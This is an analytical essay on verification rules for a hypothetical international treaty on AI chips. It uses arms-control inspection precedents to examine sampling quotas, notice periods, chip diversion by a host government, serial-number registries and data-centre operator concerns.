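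Percentage quotas cause a different problem when applied to small groups. The CFE Treaty did not specify how to round a quota of 20.8 visits, and the official analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists infers from the words "not exceed" that it meant 20. Rounding down makes little difference for a long list. But if a treaty divided 108 data centers into nine groups of 12 and set a quota of 15% for each, every group would get 1.8 visits, rounded down to one. Inspectors would have nine visits instead of 16, and with only one visit per group, they couldn't estimate the variation within any group.

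Sub-quotas protect the host's most sensitive sites, because the host knows the maximum number of visits they will receive. They can also help inspectors by making them use some visits on places they would otherwise neglect. START I's three yearly visits to closed facilities could not be used anywhere else, so inspectors had no reason to save them for working bases. The treaty also set one minimum. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, inspectors checking bases after an exercise with mobile missiles could choose at least one base for each type of missile that had taken part, even if that exceeded the usual 40% limit. A minimum like this ensures that inspectors can check every stratum.

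Splitting 18 visits into four to large sites and 14 to small ones gives a poor estimate of the total, but it can be the best deterrent. Suppose the host wants to divert 20,000 chips, either from one large site or by emptying four small ones. With ten visits to large sites and eight to small ones, inspectors have a 50% chance of reaching the large site but only an 11% chance of reaching any of the four small ones, so the host would use the small ones. With four and 14 visits, the chances are 20% and 19%, and no other split does better against a host who picks the safer option. The Neyman rule treats the shortfalls as fixed, but a cheating government can choose where to put them after seeing the quotas.

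### Caps on repeat visits

START I allowed at most two visits of each type to the same site per year, and the Chemical Weapons Convention sets the same limit for its lower-risk plants. This limit does not harm a yearly estimate of the total, because inspectors sampling without repeats visit each site at most once, and a second count at the same site would give them no information about the others.

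The cap of two visits per site per year matters at sites that can change quickly, such as a campus that receives and ships chips every week. After the second visit, the host knows that inspectors will not return until January. In Dresher's inspection game with 12 monthly periods, the inspector's score rises from −0.70 with two visits to −0.42 with four. But four visits to each of six campuses would take 24 inspections, more than a total quota of 18 allows. Repeat-visit caps therefore become a significant constraint only when the overall quota is large.

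The cap limits both disruption to the site's operator and what a rival can learn by watching the site over time, such as how fast its owner installs new chips.

### Caps by country and by inspecting state

The CFE Treaty limited the share of inspections within a country that could go to a foreign army's units, and a related rule limited inspections on each country's soil. According to an analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, if Britain had 100 objects of verification, 80 of them at home, and also hosted ten foreign ones, its quota in the baseline period would be 20 inspections, but only 18 could take place in Britain. To use the whole quota, inspectors would have to visit two British units abroad.

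Rules like these make inspectors divide visits in proportion to the number of sites. That is close to the best split when sites vary by similar amounts within each stratum, but very poor when a few sites hold most of the chips. Suppose a foreign cloud company owned all 20 large data centers and local firms owned the 280 small ones. A proportional rule would allow the company 20/300 of the 18 visits, or 1.2, rounded down to one. The standard error would be 99,400 chips instead of 36,800. Negotiators could keep the protection and avoid most of the loss of precision by calculating each owner's share from chips instead of sites. The company, with 59% of the chips, could then receive up to ten visits.

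The *Protocol on Inspection* also allowed only two teams at a time in any one military district named in the CFE Treaty. A similar rule would slow a baseline inspection if most of a country's large data centers were in one region.

When an agreement covers many countries, inspectors must first decide how to divide their visits among them. *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Sengupta and Hassan, 2018) examines this problem for the convention's lower-risk plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had the resources for nearly 100 inspections of these plants a year. From 2002 to 2007, it first drew a country at random, with equal probability, and then drew one of that country's plants. At the end of 2006, 77 countries had declared such plants. With 100 inspections split equally among them, a plant in a country with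 four plants would have about a 32% chance of a visit each year, while a plant in a country with 300 would have about a 0.4% chance.

Sengupta and Hassan looked for the selection rule that would find violations in the most countries, reasoning that one discovery in a country could justify more intensive inspections there. The best simple rule made a country's chance of selection roughly proportional to the square root of its number of plants, so a country with 100 plants would be drawn about twice as often as one with 25. Under the best rule of any form, the chance stopped rising at 340 plants, where the convention's limit of 20 inspections per country takes effect. They assumed that every inspection was equally likely to find a violation. There was little evidence to test this assumption, because the OPCW had found no violations in 521 inspections by the end of 2007.

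A limit per country keeps large countries from receiving almost every visit and spreads the deterrent to small ones. It would do the most harm in an AI agreement in which one or two countries held most of the chips, because a false declaration there could matter far more than several elsewhere. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* models an inspector dividing fixed resources between two parties, to find how much effort would deter both from cheating even if inspections sometimes miss violations.

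The CFE Treaty also barred any one state from using more than half of another's quota. If two inspecting states each made nine of the 18 visits, split five and four, each would have a standard error of 56,900 chips using only its own results. Sharing results would reduce the error to 40,200 if they had drawn their samples separately, and to 36,800 if they had planned the sample jointly. The rule therefore does harm mainly when the inspecting states do not share results. Strait and Sicherman counted reliance on allies' inspections among the choices that determine a quota, and the example suggests why, since a state that does not trust other states' counts needs more visits of its own.

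### Challenge visits charged to the same quota

Under the CFE Treaty, each challenge inspection used up one visit from the quota for declared sites. If four of the 18 data center visits went to undeclared places, the best split of the other 14 would be eight large sites and six small ones, and the standard error would rise from 36,800 chips to 43,600. Searching a suspicious warehouse may be a good use of a visit, but it doesn't help inspectors check whether the declared list is accurate.

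The shared quota limits the total number of foreign visits, of every kind, that a host must accept. The harm to inspectors depends on how often they want to make challenge inspections, and American teams made only one during the CFE baseline period. The CFE rules also reduced the harm by not counting refused requests against the challenge quota and by letting inspectors use any unused part of that quota at declared sites. Without the first rule, a host could have used up its rival's challenge quota by refusing requests.

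### What a remedy would cost

A larger quota would reduce the standard error, but halving it in the two-stratum example, from 36,800 to about 18,400, would take 40 visits, including one to every large site. The host would have to accept more than twice as many interruptions and let foreign inspectors see all its most important data centers every year.

Negotiators can also trade the number of visits against inspectors' freedom to divide them. If a host insisted on the four-to-14 ratio, inspectors would need about 29 visits to match the precision of 18 visits divided as they liked. A host that mainly wants to limit the total number of teams on its soil should prefer a small flexible quota, while one that wants to protect a few sensitive sites may find the extra 11 visits worth accepting.

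Another option is to set the quota in team-days instead of visits. The Neyman rule assumes that every visit takes the same resources. When visits differ, each stratum's share should be divided by the square root of the resources a visit there takes, according to *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, a SAS manual for statistical software. Suppose a visit takes four team-days at a large site and one at a small site, so that visiting ten large and eight small sites takes 48 team-days. With a quota of 48 team-days, inspectors could instead visit eight large and 16 small sites, which would reduce the standard error to 34,100. The host would receive the same number of inspector-days, but at 24 sites instead of 18, and a slow team would leave less time for the others.

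Transferable sub-quotas would let inspectors move visits from one type of site to another. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* reports that in October 2012 the United States had three Type Two visits left but only one Type One visit, and could not exchange one type for the other. START I allowed some flexibility, because visits to check for secret missile assembly counted against the same quota of 15 as ordinary data visits. In the two-stratum example, moving three visits, from four and 14 to seven and 11, would recover about 80% of the precision that the fixed split loses. The host, however, would be less certain how many teams would reach its sensitive sites.

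Negotiators could make that easier to accept by requiring inspectors to give up two small-site visits for each extra large-site visit. Inspectors could then move from four large-site and 14 small-site visits to seven and eight. The standard error would fall from 49,800 to 42,300, and the host would receive 15 visits instead of 18.

If inspectors could carry unused visits forward, they could hold some back without losing them at the end of the year. The host might then face a surge of inspections. If New START had allowed unlimited carryover, each side would have built up 34 unused visits during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, and could have demanded 52 the following year. Capping the carryover, for example at a quarter of the annual quota, would keep most of the benefit.

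Inspectors could also combine several years' results without asking the host for anything. Three years of independent samples would reduce the standard error from 36,800 to 21,300. If inspectors never visited the same site twice, they would see all 20 large sites within two years and 34 small ones by the end of the third. The error would then be 13,500 if no chips had moved in the meantime, but a cheating host would know which sites would not be inspected again.

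Because holdings change, an average over several years can hide a recent violation. Suppose honest record-keeping errors, some too high and some too low, produce the same standard deviations every year. In the third year the host removes 3,000 chips from each of the 20 large sites, or 60,000 in all. On average, that year's sample would show a shortfall of 60,000, about 1.6 times its standard error. The three-year average would show 20,000, which is less than one standard error and easy to dismiss. If the same chips had been missing for all three years, the average would show 60,000, or 2.8 standard errors, and inspectors would have good grounds for a complaint.

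## Notice, choice of site and movable chips

Every calculation so far assumes that the chips stay in place from when inspectors choose a site until they read the serial numbers. Treaty timetables determine how long a host has to move items in between.

| | INF quota visit | CFE declared-site visit | New START Type One visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the team lands | At least 16 hours | At least 36 hours | At least 32 hours |
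| Landing to designation | 4 to 24 hours | 1 to 16 hours | Up to 4 hours |
| Ban on moving items out | Within 1 hour of designation | None | Within 1 hour of designation |
| Designation to arrival at the site | Up to 9 hours | Up to 9 hours, or 15 in difficult terrain | Up to 24 hours |
| Teams at one time | One at a working site and one at a former site | Two in a country, or 2% of the visits due if that is more | One at any site |
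| Shortest warning before the ban or the team's arrival | 21 hours | 46 hours | 33 hours |

The last row assumes that the inspectors act as fast as the rules allow and that the host takes all the time allowed. An INF team had up to ten inspectors and 24 hours at the site, or 32 if the escort agreed. A CFE team had up to nine inspectors and 48 hours. New START's equipment list included ten flashlights and ten radiation dosimeters for each team, which suggests a team of about ten.

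### Filling a gap before the count

In the earlier example, 300 declared sites have 10,000 chips each. (The chip, site and staffing figures in this section are illustrative.) One site is missing 5,000 chips, which the host is using in a secret facility three hours' drive away. The chips sit in removable server trays of eight, so the host has to bring back 625 trays. If two technicians need 20 minutes to remove or install a tray, and ten pairs work at each end, they can move 30 trays an hour and finish in about 24 hours, including the drive.

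New START's timetable would give them 33 hours. The INF Treaty's 21 hours would be slightly too short for one crew but enough for two.

A host with chips missing from one site can load replacements into vans as soon as it hears that a team is coming, before it knows which site the inspectors will choose. If they name another site, it can send the chips back. When chips are missing from more sites than the host can fill at once, naming the site only after landing makes the host guess which ones to fill.

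With five false sites and 18 random visits a year, inspectors who count every chip have a 27% chance of finding a shortfall. If the host has an 80% chance of refilling each false site before inspectors arrive, their chance falls to 6%. Reading more serial numbers doesn't help, because the chips are there during the inspection. Refilling also makes the estimate of the total less accurate, since a refilled site adds a shortfall of zero to the sample.

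Even a host that evaded detection would lose secret use of the diverted chips for at least a day and a half after each notice, or 27 days a year with 18 visits. The interruptions might do more damage to a government using the chips for one long training run, because the whole run could stop each time.

Shorter notice would help more than a larger sample. If inspectors lived in the host country, as American monitors did at Votkinsk, they would not need to announce their arrival. The host's warning could shrink to the hour between the inspectors' choice of site and the ban on movement, which is too short to refill the site with chips from three hours' drive away. The quota could still limit the number of visits, but the host would have to accept a permanent group of foreign inspectors.

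### A ban that works in both directions

The missile treaties capped weapons, so a cheating host would have had too many at a site and would have wanted to move some out. When inspectors check a list of declared chips, the likely violation is that some are missing, so a cheating host will want to bring chips in, which a ban on removals alone would not prevent.

New START offers a starting point for a better rule. On a Type One visit, inspectors could read the serial numbers of non-deployed missiles that were at the site when the pre-inspection restrictions began. A chip treaty could likewise treat any chip that arrived after the restrictions began as absent. Inspectors would need a record of arrivals, because a chip delivered an hour after that point looks the same as one that has been there for a year.

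Enforcing the ban is harder, because the treaties relied on the weapons being large. INF inspectors could search only vehicles large enough to carry a treaty-limited item. The CFE Treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* let escorts refuse to open a container if any of its dimensions was less than two metres. New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* let a host propose excluding a building from an inspection site after making the building or its vehicle entrances too small for a missile.

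A server tray fits through an ordinary door and into an ordinary van, so a ban based on size would have to cover nearly every vehicle that leaves a data center, including those of cleaners and caterers. If 150 vehicles left a large site each day, and the team took the full 24 hours to arrive and another 24 to inspect, the ban would affect about 300 vehicles. Searching them at ten minutes each would take 50 hours of work.

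The inspectors would be absent for the first 23 of those hours, so the host would have to enforce the ban on itself. A satellite might photograph a large missile transporter leaving a base, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that lost or stolen chips are difficult to find because they look like any other computers from a distance.

Applying the ban at the doors of the server halls would be more practical than applying it at the outer gate, because fewer things come and go there. Staff could still replace a failed tray, but they would have to leave the old one in the hall until the inspectors had read its numbers. If 5% of a site's 10,000 chips failed each year, about three would fail during a two-day ban, so the rule would delay very few repairs.

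Extending the ban to all 300 sites from the moment of notice would stop the vans in the earlier example, but it would also halt deliveries and repairs across the country during the 33 hours of warning for each of 18 visits, or nearly 25 days a year. A host could reasonably refuse. It might accept a rule that let chips move during those hours as long as it reported each serial number before the chip left or entered a hall.

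### Counting the same chip twice

Suppose a host declares 10,000 chips at each of two sites but has only 12,000 across both. Inspectors count 10,000 at the first site. Before they reach the second, the host moves 8,000 chips there from the first, so they count another 10,000, for a total of 20,000.

The New START rules for consecutive inspections would have left time for much of this. A team going straight from one site to another had to name the second before it finished at the first, and the host then had up to 24 hours to take the team there. At the speed assumed above, one crew at each site could move about 5,000 chips in that time. The host would have to start with trays that the team had finished reading, and the ban at the first site would end when the team left.

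The CFE Treaty relied on bookkeeping because it did not tag tanks. The host had to explain any surplus or shortage. If the difference exceeded 15%, inspectors could follow up at the place where missing weapons were supposed to be, or at the declared site that had supposedly sent extra ones. In shared areas of a base, escorts had to say which unit each weapon belonged to. Any party could also ask a country to account for the total held by a larger formation, which made it harder to count one regiment's tanks as another's.

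A 15% threshold would be far too loose for chips. A site with 10,000 chips could be missing 1,500 before inspectors gained the right to look for them.

Serial numbers are a more direct solution. If the list gives each chip's serial number and location, inspectors can spot a chip borrowed from another site because its number is listed there. To fill a gap, the host has to bring back the particular chips it diverted. A computer could also search the list for duplicate numbers without a visit.

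The list needs a common reference time, because chips move legitimately all year. If one site reports its holdings in January and another in March, a chip that moved in February could appear on both lists or on neither. Scher and Thiergart propose a registry that owners update whenever a chip is sold. For inspections, the registry would also have to record moves between an owner's sites. The host could send the inspectors a copy covering all its sites within an hour of receiving notice of a visit, so that it could not correct a site's entry after learning that the inspectors had chosen that site.

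A complete list does not stop a host from refilling a site or putting stickers with false numbers on borrowed chips. Reading an identity stored inside the chip would be a stronger check. Scher and Thiergart report that some chips, including Nvidia's H100, already contain a secret key that could serve this purpose, but they doubt that it would withstand a capable government. The check would also take longer than reading a label, and the operator would have to let the inspectors run their test on its machine.

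Inspecting several sites at once prevents double counting only if inspectors also visit the site that lent the chips. If inspectors visit 18 of the 300 sites on the same day, and one of the 18 is a false site that borrowed from a randomly chosen truthful site, the chance that the lender is among the other 17 is only 6%. If the country had 30 sites, the chance would be 59%. Scher and Thiergart suggest gathering chips into a small number of data centers to make monitoring simpler, and having fewer sites would also make simultaneous visits much more useful.

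The INF Treaty limited simultaneous quota visits but allowed up to ten baseline inspections at once. A chip treaty might likewise allow many teams during the first count, when inspectors have no earlier record to compare with. Later, it could be enough to ban movements at every declared site within a night's drive of the one being inspected. A host would find this easier to accept than a foreign team at each of those sites, though the ban would not stop deliveries from a secret warehouse.

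### Seals between the draw and the count

A host that learned the 299 chosen serial numbers a few hours in advance could make sure that those chips were in place and ignore the rest. Inspectors should therefore draw the numbers after they reach the site and the host has handed over a plan showing which chips are in which rack. Checking the chips still takes time, so the remaining racks can stay sealed while inspectors read the first trays.

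A New START team could bring 100 unique tamper-proof seals and three rolls of tamper-evident tape. At 100 chips to a rack, the seals would cover every rack at a 10,000-chip site but only a tenth of the racks at a 100,000-chip site.

Inspectors could leave the seals in place between visits, so that the next team could see which racks someone had opened. But technicians in a working data center open racks all the time, so a broken seal would mean little unless the operator logged each repair and a camera recorded it. Scher and Thiergart make a similar point about tamper-evident chips, which can reveal interference but cannot prevent it.

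### What one team can check

Suppose two inspectors need five minutes to find a tray and record the serial numbers on it. This is slower than the 30 seconds per number assumed earlier, because it includes walking between racks. Ten inspectors working in pairs could then check 60 trays an hour.

CFE teams could split into at most three groups, and sometimes only two when another team was inspecting nearby, so the treaty would not have allowed five pairs. INF teams could form any number of groups of two or more. The table compares five groups with three, and gives hours of work without breaks. There are fewer trays than chips because some of the randomly chosen chips share a tray.

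| What the team checks | Trays | Five groups | Three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 random chips, site of 10,000 | 270 | 4.5 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 1,100 random chips, site of 10,000 | 760 | 13 hours | 21 hours |
| All 10,000 chips | 1,250 | 21 hours | 35 hours |
| 299 random chips, site of 100,000 | 296 | 5 hours | 8 hours |
| 2,950 random chips, site of 100,000 | 2,660 | 44 hours | 74 hours |
| All 100,000 chips | 12,500 | 208 hours | 347 hours |

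If inspectors work 16 of the 24 hours, a sample of 299 fits easily into one visit, whatever the size of the site. The sample of 1,100, which allows for chips away for repair, also fits if the team can split into pairs. A full count of 10,000 chips does not quite fit. A full count of 100,000 would take five pairs 13 days, and if the treaty limited each visit to 24 hours, the count would use about 13 of the year's 18 visits.

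A time limit can also restrict sampling. Five pairs would need nearly three working days for the 2,950 checks that can reveal 100 missing chips among 100,000. That is longer than an INF visit and even the 48 hours of a CFE visit. Negotiators who care about small diversions from very large sites should therefore allow longer visits at larger sites. Otherwise a host could divert a few hundred chips from its largest campus with less risk of detection.

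Equipment rules matter almost as much as the hours. CFE inspectors could bring laptops, video cameras and dictaphones. Under New START, inspectors could not use their personal electronic devices at the site, and the host supplied and operated the digital camera. If a similar rule made chip inspectors copy serial numbers by hand and doubled the time per tray, the 299-chip sample would still take only nine hours, while the full count of 10,000 would take 42.

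### What operators would want to protect

Unlike missile bases, which governments own, most large data centers belong to private companies, which rent much of the space to customers. Governments would have to persuade these companies and their customers to accept a treaty they had no part in negotiating.

Operators might object to inspections that interrupt training. If inspectors had to pull out a tray to read its chips' serial numbers, and each removal stopped a training run across the whole site for ten minutes, checking 270 trays one after another would stop it for 45 hours. Under New START, missiles that travelled in launch canisters had their serial numbers on the first stage, and the host had to repeat each number on the canister. Data centers could similarly display the eight chip numbers on the front of each tray, so that inspectors could read them without removing it.

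Inspectors would then open a small random sample of trays to check that the labels matched the chips. If 10% of the trays had false labels, opening 30 would give a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% did, the chance would be 26%. The operator could move work off each of the 30 trays before anyone touched it, as long as an inspector watched the rack in the meantime.

Commercial secrecy would be harder to protect, because inspectors walking through a hall could see the network layout, the cooling system and perhaps the names of customers. The CFE Treaty allowed covers and closed areas, but a host that kept inspectors out of a hardened aircraft shelter had to bring the aircraft outside on request. A data center operator could likewise bring the chosen trays out of a closed hall, although inspectors would then need a way to confirm which rack each tray came from.

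The CFE Treaty also allowed a country to strike, without appeal, any name from another's list of proposed inspectors. Data center operators would probably want the same power to keep out engineers who might later work for a competitor. But few people have the right expertise, and a host could use its veto to leave the other side with only its least experienced inspectors.

The treaty's confidentiality rule would satisfy operators less. Nobody could publish information from an inspection without the inspecting state's consent, so the host had no veto. A company whose customers expect privacy would want a veto, and would also want limits on what inspectors could tell their own government. A simple limit would be to let inspectors take home only the serial numbers that did not match the list, but this would weaken later checks because they could not compare full samples from different years.

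Cloud customers would make access harder to arrange. When a CFE country let another country use one of its buildings, inspectors could enter only if a representative of the user was on the escort team. The user had to keep a liaison officer available at the airport where the inspectors landed. A similar rule would let a cloud customer send someone to watch its racks, but a building with 30 customers might need 30 representatives. If one failed to appear, the host would have a reason to keep inspectors out of that part of the building. Having all the customers choose a single representative would remove this excuse.

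### Refusals and exemptions

Even a limited right to refuse could undermine random selection. Suppose five of 300 sites are false, inspectors choose 18 sites at random, and the host may refuse one visit a year without giving a reason. The host can save its refusal for the first false site that inspectors choose. Inspectors then reach a false site only if they choose at least two of the five, which cuts their chance of reaching one from 27% to 3%.

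CFE hosts had no right to exempt declared sites from inspection, but Russia used New START's exemption clause to close all its sites in August 2022. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024) describes the suspension Putin announced in February 2023 as merely confirming existing Russian policy.

A data center treaty would still need exemptions for a fire, a dangerous electrical fault or a major failure at a hospital's computing provider. It could limit each exemption to one site and a few days, and require the host to keep the server halls sealed until the inspectors entered. The postponed visit should count only once against the quota. Inspectors could also name a replacement site on the same day, so a refusal would not leave them idle.

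The host would have to claim the exemption before designation, except in a genuine emergency. If it had to publish a list of exempt sites at the start of each month, it could not wait to see which site the inspectors had chosen. The host could still put the missing chips at a listed site, so the treaty would have to stop any site from staying on the list for long. A limit of one month in any year would leave each site open to inspection for the other eleven.
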